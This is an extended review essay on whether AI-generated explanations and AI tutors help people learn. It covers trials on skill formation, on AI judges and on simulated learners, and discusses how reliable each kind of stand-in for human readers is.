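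The judges were instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, so they had reasons to prefer longer texts. They could also miss serious mistakes. They gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation whose method, counting the gates before and after each test point, gives the wrong answer in many circuits with branches.

This is good evidence that a high score from these judges doesn't guarantee that people will learn. It is weaker evidence that the judges preferred the wrong text, because the trial never compared a text they liked with one they disliked. The judges used the short expert explanations as reference answers and did not rate them as competing entries. Nobody gave the new explanations of the Island Game to human players.

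### Why did the longer explanations fail?

Ai and colleagues again suggest the cognitive window as the explanation. Reading 300 words about four imaginary tools may take more effort than looking at a simple circuit and choosing a point near the middle. If so, the same explanation might be worth reading for a circuit with 50 gates. They could test this by giving people short and long explanations of both easy and hard circuits. In their trial, the machine-written and expert texts differed in length, content and author, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

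Part of the clutter came from the prompt, which required a clear and concise explanation but also required the models to invent a name for each relevant part of the program. It also ruled out analogies and comparisons. The explanation chosen for the third lesson still compared the method to a binary search, in which each test is meant to eliminate half of the possibilities. That comparison may be the explanation's most useful sentence, but it came in the final paragraph, after the four tools and the five steps.

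Another possible cause is that one of the chosen explanations could have taught careful readers the wrong method, although the researchers judged that it explained the strategy correctly. According to the machine-written text for the second lesson, if the test succeeds, gates powered only from the test point are certainly working, while gates with other sources of power may still be faulty. This rule works for a test after gate 3 in the five-gate circuit, because gates 4 and 5 get all their power from there. But it fails for a test after gate 1. No gate gets all its power from that point, so a reader would conclude that all five may be faulty, even though only gate 1 can be faulty if the bulb lights.

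The trial is therefore fairly weak evidence of what language models can teach at their best. It used models from early 2025, which are now well behind the leading ones, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current models. Participants were members of the public who read a fixed text and couldn't ask questions. A scientist reading about their own field would know more, but the finding would also be much harder than a five-gate circuit. The cognitive window implies that an explanation can help more when the finding is harder, as long as the reader doesn't have to learn too much at once.

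### From one AI model to another

Scientists often use several related models, and what they learn about one can mislead them about the next. In *Transferable XAI* (explainable AI), Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) tested whether an explanation could help people correctly apply what they learned about one model to another. The researchers designed the explanations themselves, as tables of numbers, so the study didn't test how well language models write explanations.

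In one version, an AI model predicted a patient's risks of diabetes and heart disease from the same six facts, such as age and blood sugar. The explanation approximated each prediction by multiplying how far the patient was from average on each fact by a weight, then adding up the results. To explain the heart disease predictions, the new kind of table showed how each weight changed from the diabetes one. Body mass index counted about the same, age counted 1.6 times as much, and blood sugar counted about a fifth as much and in the opposite direction.

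Wang and colleagues recruited 400 people online, some of whom worked with predictions of air pollution instead. For the second kind of prediction, people saw either no explanation, the old weights, the new weights, or the table of changes. Everyone saw the correct outputs after each case, so those with no explanation were in effect studying examples alone.

People who saw the table of changes did best overall. They estimated the outputs more accurately, remembered the new weights better, and understood more clearly how the old and new weights were related. In a smaller study with 16 students, some who had no explanation for the second task reused the weights from the first. A few students found the table of changes too complex and preferred separate explanations.

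People's ratings again did not reflect much of this. In the health version, the type of explanation strongly affected how well people remembered the weights (p < .0001), but had no significant effect on how helpful or easy to use they found the explanation.

In this study, an answer was correct if it matched the simple sum used to explain the AI, and that sum can be wrong about the world. In the example above, higher blood sugar slightly lowers the predicted risk of heart disease, whereas doctors regard high blood sugar as a risk factor. Someone who learned the table perfectly would predict the AI's output well but would also pick up a mistaken idea about the disease. To find out whether people had learned any medicine, the researchers would have needed to compare participants' answers with what happened to patients.

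## Are people more capable after the AI is taken away?

In the experiments on machine-written rules, people had little to do besides study a text. Scientists more often read an AI's explanation in the middle of a job, while the AI is still available to do the next step for them. They may do the job better with its help but be no more able to do it alone, or even less able.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the quality of what a person produces while using the AI (Y) from their learning gain on tests without it (ΔK), including later tests and new problems.

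Records of millions of conversations with AI tools show what people produce with help, but not whether ΔK is positive. Psychologists knew long before chatbots that performance during practice can be a poor guide to lasting learning. Practice that feels hard because learners have to recall things or find their own mistakes often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly. An AI assistant removes many of these obstacles, which psychologists call desirable difficulties, unless somebody designs it not to.

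### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, in about fifty classrooms. Some practised without AI. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model (GPT-4) but gave hints designed by teachers and avoided giving solutions.

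During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while GPT Tutor students showed no detectable deficit. GPT Tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm, but its users apparently did not become much better at mathematics than students who had practised without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

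Better models may not solve the problem. GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics, but in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ruled out mistakes as the cause by giving their assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem. Adults in the United States worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 73% in the control group, and skipped almost twice as many.

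Much of that gap probably came from how the researchers selected their data. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying answers. In all, the exclusions removed 41 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second experiment with 585 people, screening them with a baseline test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77% (p = .020), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

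A six-point gap after about ten minutes with an AI is still surprising. But most of these adults would have learned fractions at school, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. Some may have tried less hard because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, which is different from being less able.

### Explanations that people could ignore

Students can copy a solution without thinking, but perhaps they would learn from one that came with reasons. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat.

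Each participant answered three different questions about each fact: one as a baseline, one with some form of help, and a final one without help. The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right, although the instructions described it as right most of the time. For comparison, people answered some questions without the AI and then found out only whether they were right. On others, they also received the explanation after answering.

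The three experiments had 251, 268 and 221 participants, and each tested a different kind of AI help. The table shows normalised gains over the baseline. Gajos and Mamykina divided any loss by the starting score, so a small drop by someone who started high did not count as a large loss.

| AI help | Gain with the AI | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI, told only right or wrong | Gain afterwards without AI, told right or wrong and why |
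|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while they had it. But people who saw a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right, even if they made their own choice first. People learned from the AI only when it gave them an explanation without a recommendation, leaving them to work out which meal the explanation supported. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and found the same result.

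Gajos and Mamykina attribute the learning from explanations alone to mental effort. Someone who reads that avocados are fatty, without a recommendation, has to look for the avocado and compare the meals, but someone who also sees the answer can click on it and skip the reasons. The researchers did not measure effort directly, but another finding supports the idea. People who said they enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who said they enjoy it less (0.39 against 0.26), while the two groups learned about equally in the comparison conditions.

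Effort doesn't explain all the results in the table, though. People who made a choice and then learned whether they were right, and why, gained as much as those who had to reason from the explanation. They had no further decision to make, so they could have ignored the reasons too. They may have paid attention because they had just found out for certain that they were wrong, whereas the Meal Assistant offered only a suggestion that might be mistaken. The screen layout may also have mattered, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only condition and to the answer in the other AI conditions.

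The learning was also of a modest kind. A typical participant finished the whole study in about six minutes, and the later question asked them to reuse a single fact in a new meal.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Professional programmers have more reason to learn than study participants choosing between pictures of meals. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

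The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = .010), and they had not finished the programming task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

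| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

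These groups are tiny, but their scores allow a rough estimate of how the group without AI did. The 24 people averaged about 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged around 66%. The programmers who asked for explanations therefore seem to have learned about as much as people who had no AI, so with this assistant, asking good questions mostly avoided a loss of learning.

The study also shows how hard such trials are to run. In a pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers warned them. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. Another pilot, with 20 people, found an effect of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.74 in the main study. The pilot's tasks differed slightly, but small studies often overestimate effects.

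Students show a similar pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with ChatGPT and 26 worked without AI. On one task, the students without AI took nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9). They also did better on a quiz about the content, both immediately afterwards and later. Just after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. By the later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line. Recalling a line of code doesn't show that a student understands it, but students who can't recall any of their own program probably didn't think about it much.

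### When ordinary chatbots helped

People can learn more with an ordinary chatbot than without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 210 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on the topic. One group could use ChatGPT with no special safeguards, and the other used the web without AI. On a test immediately afterwards, with no outside help, the group with ChatGPT access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, or about six percentage points. A week later, their lead was 0.27 standard deviations.

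The students' goals may explain why this trial came out differently. Contractor and Reyes told students that tests would follow and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with prizes of $100. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and asked them to work quickly. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 44% of the students free to use AI used it to explain difficult concepts, and only 16% used it to draft text. These students spent about as long on the task as the control group, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

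More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, so cheating may account for some of their advantage. Cheating is less likely to explain their lead a week later, unless they cheated more then too. The first test also had only five questions, which is another reason for caution.

Earlier studies with learners gave results between these extremes. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people worked on algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT hints led to significantly larger gains than no hints, but the gains from the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised programming with an AI code generator did about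 as well without it the next day as those who had practised unaided, scoring 61% on writing programs compared with 63%.

Reading a text by an AI is closer to what a scientist does with an explanation. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how well people remember facts from summaries of history. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a summary by ChatGPT or in a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read ChatGPT's summaries or Wikipedia articles about the strike or about a series of student protests. In both experiments, people who read ChatGPT's summaries answered more questions correctly, whether or not they knew that an AI had written the text, and even when the text had a political slant.

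But ChatGPT's instructions for writing the summary in the first experiment included the five quiz questions and their answers. Karell and colleagues included them so that both texts would contain the same basic facts. The experts who wrote the blog post had no such list, so ChatGPT was in the position of Hake's teacher who knows what will be on the exam. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT can make chosen facts easy to remember, but it provides little evidence about what-if questions, because the quiz had only factual questions.

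Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reached a less favourable conclusion from seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from a language model's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used a web search. Participants then wrote advice, and infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how the writers had learned, found the AI users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy. Melumad and Yun's explanation is again effort, since web users have to find and combine sources themselves, while the model does both for its users.

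Writing advice is a more demanding test than a factual quiz because the writer has to choose what matters. It is also less direct, since readers may prefer more detailed advice even if its writer didn't understand the topic better. Taylor and Richey used a different measure in *AI chatbots and political learning*, where people learned about US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users. This is compatible with the advice result if an AI summary is as good as a web search for picking up facts but worse for learning to use them.

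*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of language models as personal learning aids and found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations. But results varied so much between trials that a new one could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

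### What separates the gains from the losses

Most of these results fit the idea that people learn to do the parts of a task that they do themselves. Fan regards this as a strong candidate for the cause, but not an established one. Three of the studies Fan reviews randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help, but none randomised how much of the thinking people did, which learners chose for themselves.

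In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The hints may not explain this difference. People who had ignored the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Both of these groups had worked without AI, so the AI can hardly have caused the difference between them. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, and three easy baseline problems were too few to reveal this. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

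This problem also affects Shen and Tamkin's table and a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). In the puzzle study, once the AI was taken away, people who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't.

The evidence for giving hints instead of answers is stronger in studies where researchers assigned people to one or the other. Students with GPT Tutor avoided the losses of students with GPT Base, and in the food experiments people learned when the AI withheld its recommendation. Offering hints as an option may not be enough. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a newer study by Bastani and colleagues, in which chess students could get AI help whenever they wanted. They said in interviews that they knew overusing it would hurt their learning, but they still clicked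 for help in difficult positions. Tests weeks later still showed a performance gap.

Attempting a problem first has helped less than teachers might expect. It made no difference in the food experiments when people could switch to the AI's recommendation. It seems to work better when the AI responds to the attempt. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised writing with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned to solve programming problems with a structured tutoring system, a language model acting as a teacher or a plain chatbot. The structured system produced the largest gains, both for people who started low and for those who started high. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each group had fewer than 20 people and nobody worked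 without AI.

An AI can also ask learners to explain things themselves, which has a long record of helping people learn. Brockbank and Walker (2022) studied how explaining helps in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*. They showed students which fishing lures caught fish, then had some explain each outcome and others only describe it. Explaining helped students come up with broad, abstract rules, such as that lures with pointed shapes at the bottom catch fish, but did not change how they judged a rule once they saw it. A scientist who explains an AI's finding in their own words may therefore see a general principle in it without being any better at noticing when the principle is wrong.

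Questions can also be too hard for beginners. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, 329 students received AI feedback on their work. Those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to change, and a mixture of the two led to the most revision. Revising isn't the same as learning, but beginners who can't act on a question won't learn much from it.

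Learning also depends on how much time people spend on a task and how they use it. The students who used ChatGPT for programming finished sooner and remembered less, so they might have learned more if they had spent as long as the other students. But in Shen and Tamkin's trial, both groups took about equally long and the AI group still learned less. Its members spent part of their time writing requests to the AI, in some cases up to 11 minutes, while the other group was dealing with errors. Contractor and Reyes' students also took about as long with AI as without it, but they learned more with it, apparently because they used the time they saved on writing to read.

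### From students to scientists

Most of these learners were students or members of the public, and none of the trials taught working scientists a new finding in their own field. Scientists know more about the subject and often care more about it. Gajos and Mamykina think that experts making important decisions may engage more deeply with an AI than their participants did.

General expertise may offer little protection, however. In Fan's view, whether someone is a learner depends on the subject and the moment, so an experienced professional becomes a learner again when they meet something unfamiliar. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher on average. A chemist reading an AI's account of a new reaction mechanism is in much the same position as these programmers.

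The best evidence that elite performers differ comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggested reliance on AI went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for major international contests. This doesn't show that skill protects people from the harm, because contestants have to qualify without AI, and people who let it replace their practice would be less likely to qualify. Scientific careers have some of the same screening, but scientists can publish with AI help.

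People can also lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Budzyń and colleagues that found signs of this among doctors who perform endoscopies, after AI became a routine part of their work. That evidence is correlational and concerns a practised skill rather than understanding of something new.

A larger difference is that students in these trials needed only minutes to try the problem themselves, whereas nobody can ask a mathematician to spend two years attempting a theorem before reading the AI's proof. The AI can instead explain a finding but withhold its consequences, so that scientists can try to work them out first. In the alloy example, engineers could read why certain alloys crack in the cold, then predict which of a new set will crack before seeing the AI's predictions. People in the food experiments similarly had to find the fatty meal themselves.

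A trial could compare these engineers with a second group who see the explanation and the predictions together, and a third who practise on the same alloys without either. All of them would take a test alone a month later. The engineers who had to predict would probably do worse during training, so a company that judged the AI by performance in training would choose the wrong version.

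## Can an AI judge or a simulated reader replace human learners?

A trial that tests engineers a month after they read an AI's explanation produces a score for one text, but training a model to explain well takes thousands of scores. Soós and colleagues wanted to compare several news articles about each of 2,747 scientific abstracts. When they tested 40 articles on people, each article had 16 readers on average, and participants earned $120 for about six hours of work. At that rate, even two articles per abstract would have required almost 88,000 readings.

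Large human trials also struggle to tell good teachers from mediocre ones. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) invited about 70,000 students and analysed results from 2,383. The students took a practice version of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Those with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos. But the trial could not rank the 12 AI tutors. Each had about 160 sessions, and there were no significant differences in how much their students learned (p = .755).

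Most researchers don't attempt such tests. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only 10 measured what people learned, and only one tested transfer or memory after a delay.

Researchers use three kinds of stand-in for human learners. An AI judge reads an explanation and rates it. An AI student learns from the explanation and then takes a test. A simulated reader imitates the answers people would give before and after reading the explanation.

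### AI judges

AI judges are the easiest stand-ins for human learners to use, and they sometimes agree well with human raters. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model and experienced maths tutors scored the same responses. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They agreed more on how caring a response was (0.79) than on how useful it was (0.54), although usefulness is closer to what a learner needs.

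Other judges have done worse. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) describes a judge that scored conversations between five AI tutors and simulated students with varying levels of engagement. It agreed poorly with people about relevance (0.33). The overall correlation eventually reached 0.82, just short of the researchers' standard of 0.85. The correlation between its ranking of the tutors and another judge's was 0.80. With five tutors and no ties, this means that two pairs of adjacent tutors swapped places, so the choice of judge may have decided which tutor came first.

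Soós and colleagues found even less agreement when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated news articles for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the average human ratings. When it chose the better of two articles, it agreed with the majority of human raters on 11 of 20 pairs, about as often as expected by chance.

They also compared the judge's scores with how much people learned, which is less common. Across 40 articles, the rank correlation with readers' normalised gain was 0.29 for accuracy, 0.09 for clarity, 0.03 for relevance and −0.02 for completeness. The judge's direct estimates of how much a reader would learn had a correlation of 0.17. Standard measures that count the words and phrases an article shares with the original abstract did about as well, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.30.

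AI judges may still be useful despite this result. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from −0.09 to 0.67, so the true correlation could be fairly high. The articles also came from two systems built on the same small language model, and probably didn't differ much in how well they taught. It should be easier to distinguish a good explanation from a terrible one. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), AI judges' evaluations correctly showed that giving people no explanation was worse than giving them one, but still differed significantly from people's evaluations on most measures.

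An AI judge that agreed perfectly with human raters could still predict learning poorly. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, 51 experienced tutors compared lesson plans by the AI tutors and clearly preferred some to others, rating those by Anthropic's Opus models particularly well. Students taught by Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting gained 16.0 points, the most of any group, but those taught by Opus 5 gained 12.6, among the least. The differences in learning could be due to chance, so the experts may have been right about the plans. But a developer who chose tutors by these ratings would have no evidence that students would learn more.

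*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tests whether models can predict learners' ratings of feedback. Even perfect predictions of learners' satisfaction would be of little use here, because satisfaction is a poor guide to what they have learned. In the circuit trial, explanations that AI judges rated highly didn't help people, which Ai and colleagues blame on judging criteria that did not penalise complexity.

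### Teaching another model

An AI student takes a test, so its score depends on more than an opinion of the text. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used this idea to compare explanations of AI predictions. A "teacher" model labels film reviews as positive or negative. A student model trains on some of these reviews to predict the teacher's labels. Another copy of the student trains on the same reviews and labels, with highlighted words such as "this is one to see" to explain each label. Both students then label new reviews without highlights.

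value of the explanations = A_with − A_without

A is the share of new reviews that a student labels the same way as the teacher. The measure uses the same subtraction as Ai and colleagues' E_ex, but it scores students against the teacher's labels, so explanations can score well by passing on the teacher's mistakes.

The test has to leave out the highlights because they could give away the answer. A useless explanation might highlight the start of every positive review and the words just after the start of every negative one. A student given these highlights during the test could get every label right without learning anything about reviews. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, one student trained on highlights like these matched the teacher on 83% of reviews, while a student trained without explanations matched it on 92%.

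Genuine explanations helped the students. When people wrote the labels, highlighting their reasons raised a student's accuracy after 600 reviews from 75.5% to 81.5%. The best automatic method highlighted the words weighted most heavily by the teacher's attention mechanism, which controls how much each word influences the others. It raised one student's accuracy after 1,000 reviews from 91.5% to 93.9%. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each prediction, didn't help that student.

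However, a model can learn from explanations that would be useless to a person. If an explanation consisted of all the millions of numbers inside the teacher, a student model with the same design could copy them and match the teacher perfectly, while a person would learn nothing. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by allowing only highlighted words as explanations and by using students with different designs. But one of their training methods directly adjusted the student's attention to match the highlights, which nobody can do to a human reader.

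Thirty crowdworkers also did a version of this task. Each person saw 40 reviews with highlighted explanations of the teacher's labels, then predicted its labels for 20 new ones. People who saw the attention highlights got 69% right and those who saw LIME's got 68%, while those who saw random highlights got 75%. None of these differences was significant, but with ten people per group, the experiment could detect only very large effects. It therefore doesn't refute the ranking from machine students, but it doesn't support applying that ranking to people either. Training AlphaZero's student network could likewise show only that a machine could learn a chess concept, not that a grandmaster could.

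Differences in how people and models read may matter even more for written explanations. People lose track of a sentence when one clause sits inside another, because they have to keep the unfinished part in memory. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) points out that language models work under different limits. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people and models answered the same questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. People averaged no more than 41.7% on any kind. The models behaved differently on "garden-path" sentences than on the other kinds. These sentences lead readers towards a wrong interpretation, as in "The old man the boats", where "man" is the verb. An AI student could therefore learn easily from a paragraph that confuses most people, or struggle with one that most people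 understand.

An AI student may also know the answers before the lesson. *SLATE* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made teaching slides, addresses this by teaching languages that hardly appear on the web and testing the AI students before and after the lesson. A scientific finding from last week would also be new to the AI student, because it is not in any model's training data. But a strong model might work out the finding's consequences from the result alone, so the explanation would seem to add nothing even if it would help a person a lot.

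### Building a simulated reader

A simulated reader should get the same questions wrong as people do, so researchers need human answers for comparison. Soós and colleagues used answers from the 30 undergraduates in the crossover study described earlier.

| What they read | Correct before | Correct after | Learning gain | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 22% | 80% | 59 points | 168 seconds |
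| Paper abstract | 21% | 75% | 54 points | 92 seconds |
| Post or thread on X | 22% | 49% | 27 points | 36 seconds |

The difference between news stories and abstracts was not significant. Students spent almost twice as long on the stories, so they learned more per minute from the abstracts. Because the questions came from the abstracts, an abstract always contained the information needed to answer them, whereas a post could leave it out.

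The researchers then had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, imitate these students. The model still answers almost everything correctly when it is only told to answer as a student would, so they added four features to make it behave more like a person.

The simulation uses five personas based on patterns in the students' answers, each as often as its pattern occurred among the students. For example, a "heavy abstainer" gives up unless the answer is obvious, and an "overconfident misreader" often swaps a cause or a direction. The model reads the text and writes two versions of a short memory trace (what the persona might remember), with a probability for each. The program picks one version, and the model has to answer from it without looking at the text again. The model gives a probability for each possible answer, including "I do not know", and the program draws one at random according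 to those probabilities.

The table shows the effect of adding these features one at a time. The last column is the correlation between simulated and human learning gains.

| Version | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | Correlation with human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 41% | 24% | |
| Plain model | 92% | 8% | 0% | −0.06 |
| Personas added | 90% | 10% | 0% | −0.04 |
| Memory trace added | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.07 |
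| "I do not know" added | 53% | 9% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Stated probabilities added | 38% | 31% | 31% | 0.26 |

The human figure of 35% is lower than the roughly 45% implied by the students' average scores before and after reading, so this comparison may have used only part of the data. Even so, the plain model clearly gets far too many answers right to simulate these students, and telling it to play a weak student hardly changes that. The full version comes close to the students' overall pattern of answers.

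The close match is less impressive because the researchers adjusted the simulator to fit the students' answers and based its personas on the same students. The simulator also matched only roughly how many questions students got wrong, and was much worse at predicting which ones.

A correlation of 0.26 means that the simulated gains account for about 7% of the variation in human gains. Only ten students read each text, so the human gains are noisy and even a perfect simulator would not have reached 1. But some of the texts were posts and others were full articles, so a simulator could achieve some correlation just by detecting that longer texts contain more answers. Telling apart two articles about the same finding is probably harder.

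Their second human study is a better test because the participants and the articles were new. It compared articles by two AI systems. People's normalised gains averaged 0.72 for one system and 0.78 for the other, while the simulated gains were 0.33 and 0.38. The simulator ranked the systems correctly but underestimated the learning by more than half. On individual topics, the simulated gains again correlated only weakly with people's. Soós and colleagues say the simulator does not replace testing people.

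The simulator's scripted mistakes are another reason to doubt that it could detect confusing writing. The researchers prompt its personas to make errors such as overlooking the word "not" or reversing an increase and a decrease. These are reasonable guesses about how people misread. But if a paragraph confuses people in a way the researchers did not anticipate, the model will probably understand it and make one of the scripted mistakes instead.

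### Do simulated learners behave like real ones?

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "competence paradox" in simulated students. Developers train a model to know as much as possible, then tell it to act as though it knows little. The model can't forget a method it knows, so its wrong answers tend to be small departures from expert reasoning rather than the stable misconceptions that students have. For example, a student who thinks that heavy objects fall faster will apply this idea to every question about falling, while a model playing that student may apply it to one question but not to the next.

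Simulating learners may get harder as models improve. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), earlier research found that strong models outperform average students unless guided, while weaker ones may match students only by coincidence. A weak model can get the same score as a class of students but miss different questions.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested simulated students in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using almost 2,000 real online conversations between tutors and middle-school students about maths problems. They stopped each conversation at the student's turn, had a model write the next message, and compared it with what the student wrote. When the student had made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2% of the time, and GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, about 1%. A much smaller model they had trained on real conversations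 did so 8% of the time.

Part of this failure is unavoidable, because another real student would often have made a different error too. To say what a good score is, Scarlatos and colleagues would need to know how often two students make the same error. Their trained models did better on most other measures, such as whether the student answers the question or does something else. But errors matter for testing explanations, because an explanation that corrects a common misconception helps only learners who have it. A simulated learner without the misconception will not show the benefit.

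Limiting what the model can remember is more promising than telling it to act like a novice. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulator that can extract only a limited number of statements from a text and must answer questions from those alone. The limit resembles Soós and colleagues' memory trace, but is based on research into how working memory constrains young readers. The human dataset is also far larger, with more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils to 750 questions about 156 texts, so researchers can check a simulator against individual questions as well as overall scores.

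Simulated students have done better at some other tasks. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, cites a study in which simulated answers correlated at 0.72 with data from real students and helped assess the quality of test questions. Assessing questions is easier than predicting learning. A simulator can estimate a question's difficulty from a single set of answers, but to evaluate an explanation, it has to predict how the explanation will change those answers. Yuan and colleagues draw the same distinction between simulating performance and simulating learning.

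Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should validate a simulator for its intended use. To compare explanations, they need to check that the simulated learner responds to different explanations as people do, not just that its messages sound like a student's or that its average score is right. They also warn of circularity when a simulated student and an AI judge share biases. An explanation might then do well with both because it suits language models, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

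### Ranking drafts and certifying explanations

A weak predictor can still be useful for choosing among many drafts. Suppose that an AI writes ten explanations of why certain alloys crack in the cold, and that a simulated reader's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with how much engineers would learn from each. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the top-scoring draft will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the simulated score. Its expected advantage in real learning is

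0.26 × 1.54 ≈ 0.40

standard deviations, measured across drafts. This would be a worthwhile improvement for very little money, if the correlation is really that high among drafts about the same finding, which nobody has shown.

The same predictor gives almost no information about whether a particular explanation works. Knowing the explanation's simulated score would reduce the uncertainty about its real effect by only about 3%, since √(1 − 0.26²) is 0.97. The simulated scores can also be far off for every text at once, as they were in Soós and colleagues' second study. A company that announced a simulated gain of 24 points would have no good reason to believe that people had gained close to that much.

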